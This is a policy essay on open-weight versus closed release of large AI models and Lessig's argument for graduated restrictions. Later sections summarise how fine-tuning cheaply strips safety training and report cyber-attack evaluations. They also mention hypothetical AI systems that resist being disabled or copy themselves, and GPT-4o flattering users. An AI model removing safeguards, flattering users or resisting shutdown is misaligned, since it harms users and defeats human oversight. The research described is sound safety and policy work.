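# Open-weight or proprietary release of large AI models, and Lawrence Lessig's case for graduated regulation

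## What is published when a model is released

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. The company that trained the model can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, which makes the model proprietary, or closed. Or it can post the file on a public website for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

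A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and close their accounts. It gives up most of that control when it publishes the weights. A hospital, a university or a competitor can then use the model without asking permission, keep its own data in-house, and continue using the model if the developer raises prices or goes bankrupt. The choice therefore affects safety, competition between companies, and how much control a government has over a model once it exists. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who co-founded Creative Commons, spent much of his career defending the free sharing of code and culture. But he argues that some weights should not be released openly, and that rules should tighten as a model's capability and risk rise. Defenders of open release reply that restrictions would have serious drawbacks and prevent little harm.

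Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, prompted the current dispute. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). That summer Washington debated banning open models but decided against it.

### Weights, code and data

To train a model, a developer collects a huge amount of text, images and other material and runs it through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the model's output improves. The weights are the final values of those numbers. They are also called parameters, though that word can cover a few other settings. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses "model" to mean the weights, the architecture (the plan by which the numbers combine) and the inference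 code together.

Inference code loads the weights and uses them to turn an input into an output. It is not useful without weights, and much of it is generic. Anyone with the Kimi K3 weights and the right machine can start the model with a one-line command in vLLM or SGLang, two free programs that serve many different models.

Anyone with the weights and inference code can run the model offline, so that nobody else sees the inputs, and make unlimited copies. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, while someone else might do so to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

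Training code is the program used to train the original model. It does not contain the model, but a person who has it, along with data and many chips, can train a different model by the same method. Moonshot AI published some of this code with Kimi K3. *Kimi K3开放日*, the company's release-day statement, lists the weights, a technical report and three tools: a communication library, a fast implementation of part of the model's architecture, and a system of sealed environments for training agents. It lists no training data.

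Training data matters most to people who want to check a model rather than use it. They could search the data for copyrighted books, private records, or questions from the tests on which the developer reports high scores. With both the data and the training code, a well-funded outsider could rebuild something close to the original. Developers seldom publish the data, probably mainly because of copyright and trade secrecy.

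Ordinary software has no real equivalent of this split. A programmer with a program's source code can read it, find the line that produces a particular behavior and change it. Nobody can read through trillions of weights and see which ones to change, so having the weights gives someone much more than a finished program would, but much less than its source code would.

### Degrees of release

There are several levels of release between "open" and "closed". Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, labels models as unreleased, available through an API, open-weight with restricted use, or open-weight without restriction. Two other levels are hosted fine-tuning and the publication of everything.

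When a developer uses a model only internally, outsiders know only what it chooses to tell them. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased in this sense.

Hosted access is the usual arrangement for closed models. A customer sends a request to the developer's server, through a website or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another), and gets the output back but never receives the weights. The developer can filter requests, and can change or withdraw the model at any time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their flagship models this way.

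Some developers also sell hosted fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy over the same channel. Customers get a model fitted to their needs without receiving the weights, and the developer can inspect the examples and reject some.

Weights released under a restrictive licence are available to everyone, but the licence limits who may use them and for what. Epoch AI places Google's Gemma 4 31B in this category. The limits are legal, not technical, so a person who ignores them still has a working model, and the developer's remedy is to find that person and sue. A company with lawyers and a reputation will take such terms seriously, but a criminal has no reason to.

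A free licence imposes few conditions. Epoch AI labels OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 "unrestricted". Developers rarely publish everything. One exception is a public consortium in Switzerland, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

A company can release different models in different ways, and can change how a model is available over time. Alibaba has published the weights of some Qwen models but offers others, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through hosted access. Moonshot sold hosted access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights. It offered the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its servers from 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November.

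### What counts as open source

Companies like to use the phrase "open source", which has a settled meaning in software. The Open Source Initiative has published a definition for AI, version 1.0. Under this definition, an open-source AI system is one that anyone may study, modify, share with or without changes, and use for any purpose without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer has to publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the initiative calls "data information".

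Data information means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It includes a full description of where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, along with lists of the data that is publicly available or for sale. It does not have to include the data itself. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that training data is not the equivalent of source code, because practitioners do not necessarily go back to it when they modify a trained model. That is a fair account of how people work, but if a developer publishes only a description of the data, outsiders cannot search the data for a particular patient's record.

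Meta's Llama models show how the licence alone can keep a release from being open source. Meta presented Llama 2 as open source in July 2023, but Fortune (2023) pointed out a little-noticed clause that required any organisation with more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the release to obtain a separate licence from Meta. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* still contain the clause.

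Meta counts users only once per version, in the calendar month before the version comes out. A start-up that passes 700 million users two years later is not affected, and in practice the clause applies to a handful of Meta's largest rivals. It still breaks the definition, since the freedom to use a system without asking permission has no exception for big companies. *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, which the initiative published before it had an AI definition, objected on the older ground that an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. Llama 2's terms were also a problem because they barred people from using the model to improve other large language models. The initiative reached the same verdict on the Llama 3 series in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, and said it did not need the new AI definition to do so.

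A fully free licence would not have been enough either, because the definition also requires a data recipe. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included one. "Open-weight" is therefore the accurate term for practically every well-known model that people call open source.

Moonshot seems to accept this. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credited the company with consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page is permissive for most users, but a company that sells hosted access or hosted fine-tuning, and whose corporate group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Consumer products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely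 internal use is exempt from both conditions.

Meta's clause is aimed at rival technology giants, while Moonshot's applies to cloud companies that could take the free weights and undercut Moonshot's own hosted service. Because the revenue test covers any twelve-month period, a small host can become subject to the obligation as it grows.

### The size of the file and the machine it needs

A computer stores each parameter as a string of bits, and eight bits make a byte. The size of a model therefore follows from one line of arithmetic:

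size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 4 trillion bits, or about 500 gigabytes (GB). Using fewer bits per parameter makes the file smaller but the numbers less precise. Developers commonly train at around 16 bits and round the weights afterwards, which usually makes the model somewhat worse.

| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
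|---|---|---|---|
| 31 billion parameters (Gemma 4 31B) | 62 GB | 31 GB | 15.5 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Moonshot used 4-bit weights for Kimi K3 and trained the model with the rounded numbers during the later stages, which limits the accuracy lost to rounding. The formula gives a size of 1,400 GB, but Willison found 1,560 GB on the download site. Part of the difference comes from the number format, which adds a shared 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 weights. This brings the size to 4.25 bits per weight, or about 1,490 GB. The rest most likely comes from parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

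A disk that can store Kimi K3's 1,560 GB of weights is cheap, but to run the model at a useful speed, the weights have to be in the fast memory attached to the processors, which is scarce. A good gaming graphics card has 24 or 32 GB, enough for Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits but far too little for Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible. Each B300 has up to 288 GB of memory, so the weights alone need at least six chips, and the model needs further memory for the text it is processing. Servers of this class usually hold eight chips. Companies and universities buy them, but hardly any individuals do.

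Kimi K3's design reduces the computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) but not the memory the model needs. The model consists largely of 896 blocks called experts, and it uses 16 of them, plus two that are always on, for each token. Only 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters are used for a given token. The next token may need different experts, however, so all of them have to be available. An owner can keep some of them in ordinary memory or on disk, but the model will then run very slowly.

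Access to the weights does not provide the means to run them, so most people who want to use Kimi K3 will rent a server or pay a company that already has one. Willison counted seven providers offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of the release, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Because the weights were published, these customers could choose among sellers.

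Mozilla's developer survey also supports this. The most common complaint was high infrastructure or computing costs, cited by 27% of the 1,411 respondents, and open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes the gap to poor tooling rather than weak models.

The hardware barrier is also temporary for any fixed level of ability, because small models keep improving. Epoch AI reported in August 2025, in its running list of findings *Open-weight models*, that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. "Frontier" means at or near the highest capability reached at the time.

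### Who publishes, and how far behind they are

At the end of 2026, most of the strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, among the ten that OpenRouter's customers used most in August, measured in tokens. American companies release open weights too. Google publishes its Gemma models, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Amazon released Ergo, now the leading American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Meta has moved away from open weights with Muse Spark, which Epoch AI listed as available only through an API when it came out in April.

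*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) provides the newest measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the day on which a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

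The 93-day figure includes the time since Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, when the model was only 64 days behind. The figure will keep growing by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in early 2025. In May, Epoch AI used a different index and put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. It described the difference in ability as similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On general tests, an open-weight model can therefore do what the best public closed model could do roughly two to four months earlier.

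Open-weight models seem to lag further behind the frontier on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. This may be because some open-weight developers tune their models to the public tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, also estimated a longer lag than most, placing DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

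Open-weight models also lag further behind in hacking, the ability that worries governments most, than they do on average. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached that figure for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models.

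AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together just before its weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how it performed on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. The testers also had it attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In one attempt out of ten, it completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders, so the result applies to small and badly protected systems.

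These figures compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open-weight models are further behind the best private models than outsiders can measure.

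## Lessig's argument that some model weights should not be free

If open-weight models keep trailing the frontier by a few months, anyone will soon be able to download a model that does what only the best closed models can do today. Lawrence Lessig argues that developers should not let just anyone download models above some level of ability. His position is surprising because he co-founded Creative Commons, whose ready-made licences let authors give away part of their copyright, and sat on the boards of the Free Software Foundation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. TIME described him in 2024 as a founding figure of internet law.

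Lessig is best known for *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), which argues that computer code regulates behaviour as law does. A law can forbid people to copy a film, but a disc player that cannot copy films has much the same effect without police or courts. Similarly, a hosted model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent enforces a rule through code. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who has them can remove that rule by training the model not to refuse. Lessig's thesis is also a reason to be wary of closed models, because a company that alone controls the code makes the rules for all its customers.

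Lessig does not simply trust those companies. He represented some of the 13 current and former employees of AI laboratories who published an open letter in 2024 calling for a right to warn the public about dangers in their work (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024, *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers*).

### The five premises

Lessig set out his view of weights in an essay for The Economist on 29 July 2024. He also discussed it in an interview with Transformer, a publication about AI policy, and he returned to the dangers of AI in a Harvard Law Today article of April 2026 about a course he teaches. Together these give an argument with five premises:

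1. AI is a category of very different technologies, so one rule about openness cannot suit all of them. Harvard Law Today calls AI a category that runs from chatbots to medical imaging and fraud detection, in a sentence about Lessig's concerns. The wording is the reporter's and not a quotation from Lessig.
2. The parts of a model differ in what they teach people and what they enable people to do. Pedro (2024), in *Should AI models be freely available by Lawrence Lessig*, a reader's summary of the Economist essay, lists the parts as source code, training data, inference code and weights. By Pedro's account, Lessig would share the first three without constraint and put significant restrictions on the weights.
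3. The danger in the weights grows with the model's capability. The essay's subheading attributes this view to Lessig, and Harvard's centre for internet research reproduces it in the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar*.
4. A developer cannot undo a release. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, Lessig compares an open-weight model to a bomb that its maker gives away and may have no way to defuse.
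5. Past some level of capability, the risk outweighs the benefit. The Berkman Klein Center quotes the essay on this: "At some point, that risk is clearly too great."

Lessig concludes that developers should publish weights below that level and withhold them above it. The term "graduated regulation" describes this position and is not a quotation from him.

The argument does not need the premise about AI as a category, since a person could think that all AI is one technology and still hold that its most capable versions are too dangerous to give away. The premise helps guard against careless laws. The fact that one program can write computer viruses is little reason to restrict the weights of another that reads X-rays. Sophia Heimowitz, a student on Lessig's course, told Harvard Law Today that she came away seeing the AI problem as "very disparate and diverse".

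However, the premise is less useful than it seems for the largest models, because a general-purpose model combines many of these technologies in one file. Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a simulated company network, but people also use it for ordinary office work. A rule that withheld its weights from attackers would also make them unavailable to everyone else.

### What each part teaches and enables

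The training code shows how a developer made a model, and the data shows what the model learned from. People can learn less from the weights, since nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. Restricting weights therefore withholds less knowledge than restricting source code would, which is the best reason for treating the two differently.

People can learn from a model's weights. Researchers need them to study how the model works internally, and anyone who wants to test it without the developer's permission needs them too. Lessig acknowledges this benefit but writes that it "must be weighed against the enormous risk of misuse".

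*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides AI more finely than Lessig does, into compute (the chips and the time on them), data, source code, weights and system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user types anything). Compute is missing from the four parts in Pedro's summary, but it matters to Lessig's proposal because anyone with the training code, the data and enough chips could rebuild much the same weights. Free code and data are therefore safe only while training costs more than dangerous people can pay. That cost would stop a lone criminal or a small terrorist group, but not a hostile government.

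Current practice is also almost the reverse of what Lessig recommends. Moonshot and most other open-weight developers release their weights, which he would restrict, and keep secret the data that he would have them share.

*Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that science and society need models that are truly open source. This fits Lessig's view that people learn fairly little from weights alone. But the paper proposes publishing the rest of the model as well as the weights, and a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment on a frontier model would get little help from code and data without the weights.

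American law may come to make a similar distinction between a model's parts. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the constitutional guarantee of free speech probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

### The comparison with open-source software

Defenders of open weights often start with the success of open-source software. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of 24 July 2026, opens with the programmers of the 1980s who challenged the belief that software would advance only under tight company control. Their successors' code now supports most of the internet, and the US military uses it for critical missions. According to Astral Codex Ten's August 2026 blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred others backed the letter's position.

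Lessig had rejected this comparison two years earlier. When Transformer raised the argument that access to code had made earlier technologies safer and more inventive, he called it "obviously fallacious" and cited nuclear weapons as a counterexample. He said a person can believe in GNU/Linux, the free operating system, without believing that every risk should be open to the world.

Lessig seems to be right about safety. Open-source software can become safer because many people read the code and find flaws, and users install the corrected version. Nobody can find a dangerous ability in a model's weights by reading them. If a developer learns to remove one, the people who wanted that ability will keep the old file. The comparison with open-source software is much stronger for cost and independence from a supplier, and Lessig's objection does not affect those benefits.

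Bengio (2024), a Turing Award winner, came to a similar view, writing that he had supported open source all his life but did not see it as an end in itself. Elizabeth Seger and others at the Centre for the Governance of AI also argued that developers would probably soon build some models whose open release would carry extreme risks that outweigh the benefits. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* reports that they proposed licensing requirements, liability and fines as means of enforcement.

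Critics have mostly argued against the general position or particular bills rather than against Lessig by name, though The Economist also ran an essay on the other side. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, a newsletter article against the California safety bill that Lessig supported, grants that models may become too risky to release openly, since anyone can currently get round their protections. It still opposes the bill, arguing that a similar law in the early days of computing would have left the industry worse off. For critics who grant this risk, the dispute is over what the law should do before anyone knows which models are too risky.

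### Bad men and runaway systems

Lessig told Harvard Law Today that he sees two broad kinds of danger. "Bad man" threats come from people who get access to AI and use it to build biological weapons, disrupt economies or commit fraud on a huge scale. The "runaway threat", a term he takes from technologists, is that people may be unable to control AI systems that become superintelligent.

Someone who intends harm can download an open-weight model and train away its refusals in private, with no account to lose. How much this matters depends on what information the model can provide, since one that provides no more chemistry than a school textbook is of little use to a poisoner.

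Capability is an imperfect guide even here. Transformer lists harms to which open-weight models have already contributed significantly, including fake nude images of real people, sexual abuse material and scams. These crimes do not require a frontier model, so a rule that covers only highly capable models would not address them. Lessig's argument about weights concerns catastrophes, and these crimes need separate laws.

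The link between open weights and runaway systems is weaker, as events in 2026 showed. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes experiments by AI companies that led to cyberattacks on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The attacks involved unreleased models whose weights nobody outside the companies had.

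danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, goes further and argues that the runaway threat lies almost entirely inside the leading laboratories. On this account, current open-weight models cannot work well enough or long enough to start improving themselves, and smaller developers lack the computing power to use them that way. The laboratories' private models are also far ahead at AI research. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about computing power is a good one. It applies to the open-weight models of today, and says less about those that will match today's private models later on.

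Lessig told Transformer that he is particularly worried about somebody deploying a system "with a directive to protect itself against anybody who's attempting to disable it". This example combines the two threats, since a person starts the trouble and then nobody can stop it. Open weights make this case worse because no company can turn off every copy of a model once thousands of people have the file. The developer of a hosted model can turn off the servers, provided that the model has not copied itself elsewhere.

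Closed weights thus improve the chance of recovering from some runaway systems, but they do little to prevent a laboratory from creating one. A rule about release would reduce much of the bad-man threat but only a small part of the runaway threat. To reduce the rest, governments would need rules about what companies do with models before release, as MacCarthy and Beier propose.

### What Lessig concedes

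Lessig has never argued that all weights should stay private. Transformer reports his view that the models of 2024 were unlikely to pose a significant risk, although later ones might. Members of Congress had quoted a federal report which advised that government "should not restrict access" to models with widely available weights "at this time". A month after the Economist essay, Lessig (2024) replied in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*: "True, it shouldn't". His reply is consistent with the essay if there is a dangerous level that no open-weight model had yet reached.

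He also told Transformer that open-source projects are the only way AI will be accessible to the developing world. That is a large concession. The sentence from The Economist sets the risk of misuse against what weights can "teach". A school in a poor country that relies on a free model may learn nothing from the weights, but it gets a working tutor it could not otherwise afford. If such uses count as benefits, the risk has to be considerably higher to outweigh them. The people who would lose most from a restriction would probably also have no say in it.

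The words "at this time" are now more than two years old. Astral Codex Ten reported in August 2026 that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Lessig has kept writing and speaking about AI, but mostly about other questions. The Berkman Klein Center lists a May 2025 essay on AI and public deliberation and an October 2025 Supreme Court brief on copyright, but no new piece on weights up to April 2026. His October 2026 essay, *Zombie Copyright* (Lessig, 2026), is also about copyright.

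Lessig's closest recent remark to this argument is in the Harvard Law Today article on the course, where he said, "We're not ready to deal with the threat from this generation of technology." He sounds more worried than in 2024, when he put the danger in future models. But he was speaking of AI in general, so the remark is not a call to restrict any particular open-weight model.

### What would ease the worry

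Lessig named three developments that might make him worry less: a kill switch built into chips for use on dangerous models, a way to stop people from removing an open-weight model's safeguards, and progress on controlling AI in general. "We don't have any of those things right now," he told Transformer.

A kill switch would restore some of the control a developer loses on release. It is also a clear case of regulation by code, since the machine would enforce the order to stop whether or not its owner agreed. For this to work, every chip that can run the model at a useful speed would need the switch, and the chips people already own would not have it. Somebody would also have to hold the power to turn off other people's computers, and Lessig's early work is a good guide to how that could go wrong. For example, a government could use the switch against a model that helps its critics.

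If safeguards could survive modification, a company could publish a capable model that helps with chemistry homework and still refuses to help with nerve agents after a bad actor has fine-tuned it. Such a model would be less free than the ones people download now, and it would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, because its safeguards would prevent some modifications. Lessig's condition would therefore permit companies to publish powerful weights but limit how people could modify them.

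Better methods of controlling AI models would help with runaway systems, and would help just as much inside closed laboratories. They would not stop someone who wants to use a model to do harm, because that person may have excellent control over it.

These conditions make the position more flexible than a fixed limit on capability, because whether weights are too dangerous to publish depends on the protections available as well as on the model. A model that is too risky to release this year might be acceptable in three years if someone has found a reliable safeguard by then.

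### Where the line would be, and who would draw it

With "at some point," Lessig claims that a line exists but gives no way to find it. The nearest thing to a number in his writing comes from SB 1047, the California bill he defended, which initially covered models that cost at least $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune. Those figures determined which companies had to adopt safety protocols. They cannot serve as his line for withholding weights, because he was emphatic that the bill did nothing to restrict access to models.

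Cost would be a poor threshold for regulation. Small models soon match older frontier models, so the cost of a given ability falls quickly. A dollar limit would cover the first model with a dangerous ability but miss cheaper models that later gain it. Tests of the ability itself, such as the simulated network attack, come closer to measuring what worries Lessig, but they have to cover the right dangers, and somebody has to decide what score is too high.

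Lessig does not think companies can be left to decide. In Battelle Media's *Why Can't We Regulate the Internet Like We Regulate Real Space?* (2024), he recalls a Facebook safety engineer who gathered evidence of colleagues trying to make the site safer, only for the company's leaders to veto their recommendations. He concludes that a competitive market needs government as an outside force, but adds that people give up on that idea because they see a government "completely incapable of regulation".

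The proposals he has signed reflect that difficulty. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) recommended SB 1047 partly because it was mild. They pointed out that it had no licensing system, required no permission to train or deploy a model, and relied on companies to assess their own risks. In April 2025 Lessig joined Hinton, Bengio and others in supporting another California bill, SB 813. Their letter, which Fathom (2025) published, describes independent bodies of experts, civil society leaders and industry leaders that would write safety standards and assess developers against them. The state's attorney general would accredit these bodies. Participation would be voluntary, and companies that took part would get certain legal protections.

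Having independent experts regularly revise a standard is a sensible way to deal with a technology that changes every few months. But a voluntary scheme does not fit well with the rest of Lessig's argument, because if nobody can undo a release, a single company that stays out can make a dangerous model permanently available. Legal protection in California may not matter much to the Chinese companies behind most of the strongest open-weight models. To enforce the limit that the Economist essay describes, a government would need the power to forbid a release, and other governments would have to forbid it too, but neither proposal provides for this.

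### Acting without knowing the risks

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who helped plan Lessig's course, told Harvard Law Today that experts do not agree on what AI can do now or where it is heading. He asked how far society should try to prevent problems and how far it should wait and respond once more is certain. Lessig leans towards prevention. He said in the same article that governments understood what nuclear weapons threatened, but with AI "we don't know what the risks are".

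In 2024, Lessig argued for acting despite uncertainty, in response to members of Congress who had dismissed catastrophic harm as hypothetical. He distinguished people who think severe harm is unavoidable, people who think it is impossible, and the majority, who give it a probability, such as a 10% chance in ten years. He argued that only someone certain that the harm is impossible could say there was no reason for a law. He added that the absence of past disasters proves little, because the law's purpose is to prevent the first one.

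That is a good argument for precautions with little downside, such as safety tests and protocols. It is a weaker argument for withholding weights, which deprives many people of something useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release would bring benefits worth 100 over a year and that a catastrophe would do 10,000 in harm. Release is then worthwhile only if the chance that it causes the catastrophe is below 1%. Experts who think the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% face an average expected harm of 505, so they should not release the model yet. If the catastrophe would do only 1,000 in harm, the same experts face an expected harm of about 50 and should release it. The size of the possible harm changes the decision, even though the experts are equally uncertain in both cases.

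Because release is permanent, developers have an added reason to wait if they can learn something by waiting. In the first case, suppose six months of tests would show which of the two probabilities is right. Half the time, the developer would learn that the chance is 0.1% and could release the model with half the year's benefit remaining. That benefit is worth 50, and subtracting the expected loss of 10 leaves 40. The other half of the time, the developer would keep the weights private and gain nothing, so the average gain is 20. This is better than immediate release and slightly better than never releasing the model. A developer who waits without running any tests gains nothing, and the delay achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

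Restrictions can also do lasting damage. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the AI teaching group fast.ai, objects on these grounds to laws that try to ensure the safety of models themselves. It argues that if AI is powerful enough to threaten everyone, such laws may leave that power in very few hands, and the imbalance could itself destroy society. Lessig's argument treats publication as irreversible, but a company or government that gained overwhelming power from a model only it possessed might be just as hard to dislodge. That risk depends partly on how long the restriction lasts, and is much lower for a delay of a few months than for a permanent ban.

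*Radical Optionality*, a 2026 policy paper, offers an alternative to both early restriction and waiting. It assumes that AI could bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what abilities or risks such systems will have, and that governments will have to oversee them in some way. It recommends building the institutions for that now to keep many options open. For open weights, that could mean funding government testers and deciding in advance who may order a delay, without yet setting the threshold for one.

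In the autumn of 2025, Lessig and Jack Goldsmith taught a related course, Legal Architecture for AI National Security Contingencies, which covered cybersecurity, lawful government surveillance and officials' powers in a crisis. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, helped teach several of the classes. Lessig and Goldsmith plan to offer the course again.

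## What a developer can no longer do once weights are public

Lessig's claim that a developer cannot undo a release is the least disputed part of his argument. Even *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper against restricting access, acknowledges that people can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power. The main disagreements are about how well developers control closed models in practice, and whether researchers can build safeguards that survive a release.

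### Controls on a hosted model and on a downloaded one

Once a customer has a model's weights, very few of the developer's safeguards against dangerous requests still work. When the developer hosts the model, a filter may block a request before it reaches the model, the model may refuse, or a second filter may hold back the answer. If the customer keeps trying, the developer may notice the pattern and close the account.

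| Control | Model on the developer's server | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Customers can try to talk the model round | Users can also train the refusals away |
| Filters | Every request passes through them | Users can leave them out |
| Monitoring | The developer can see requests and look for patterns | The developer sees nothing |
| Closing accounts | The customer loses access | There is no account to close |
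| Correcting faults | One update reaches every customer | Old copies keep the fault |
| Withdrawal | The model stops for everyone | Only new downloads stop, and only on sites that cooperate |

Filters are the easiest control to lose because they are separate programs that run alongside the model. Some developers publish filters with their weights anyway. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes this as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, although anyone can disable the filters. A school that installs a free model for its pupils, for example, would want to keep the filter.

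Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can filter requests and close accounts as a developer can. But the developer usually cannot make the host do so, and a customer turned away by one host can try another or run the model on a rented server. Licence terms are no substitute for these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

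Without monitoring, a developer also learns much less about how people use its model. Researchers are working on partial substitutes, such as identifying marks hidden in the weights and statistical tests of whether one model was derived from another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models as a research need, because prevention alone is unreliable once weights are public. Such tools could help investigators identify the model used in an attack, but only after the attack has happened.

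*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show that a developer can roll back a hosted model for all its users, but not one whose weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected file, but everyone with the old one would have to choose to replace it.

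Stopping downloads can still slow the spread of a faulty model, as UK AISI points out, and a safer replacement can make the model obsolete sooner. These measures probably work quite well for ordinary users, who tend to move to newer models anyway, but they do nothing about people who want the old model because of its fault.

A developer can delay the loss of control by releasing a model in stages, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. While the model is only on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its plans. It could also publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its servers, so that nobody can run the full model without the developer. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of small models, and that nobody yet knows what this would cost for a large one. Constant traffic between the two parts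 also slows the model down.

### Why further training removes safeguards

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. If that text includes dangerous chemistry, the model learns some of it. A much shorter second stage teaches the model to behave as an assistant and refuse certain requests. This stage mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place.

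Anyone with the weights can continue training the model on different examples, using the same process that made refusals more likely to make them less likely. Because this does not have to teach the model anything new, removing a safeguard costs far less than training a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several early results. One team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, and another needed only about a hundred examples.

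Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may make it less safe without knowing it, because standard tests often miss the change.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested how general the problem is by subjecting 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering, searching for the most effective version of each. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal. A grading program scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. After the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters produced scores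 of 0.88 and 0.93, so larger models do not seem safer.

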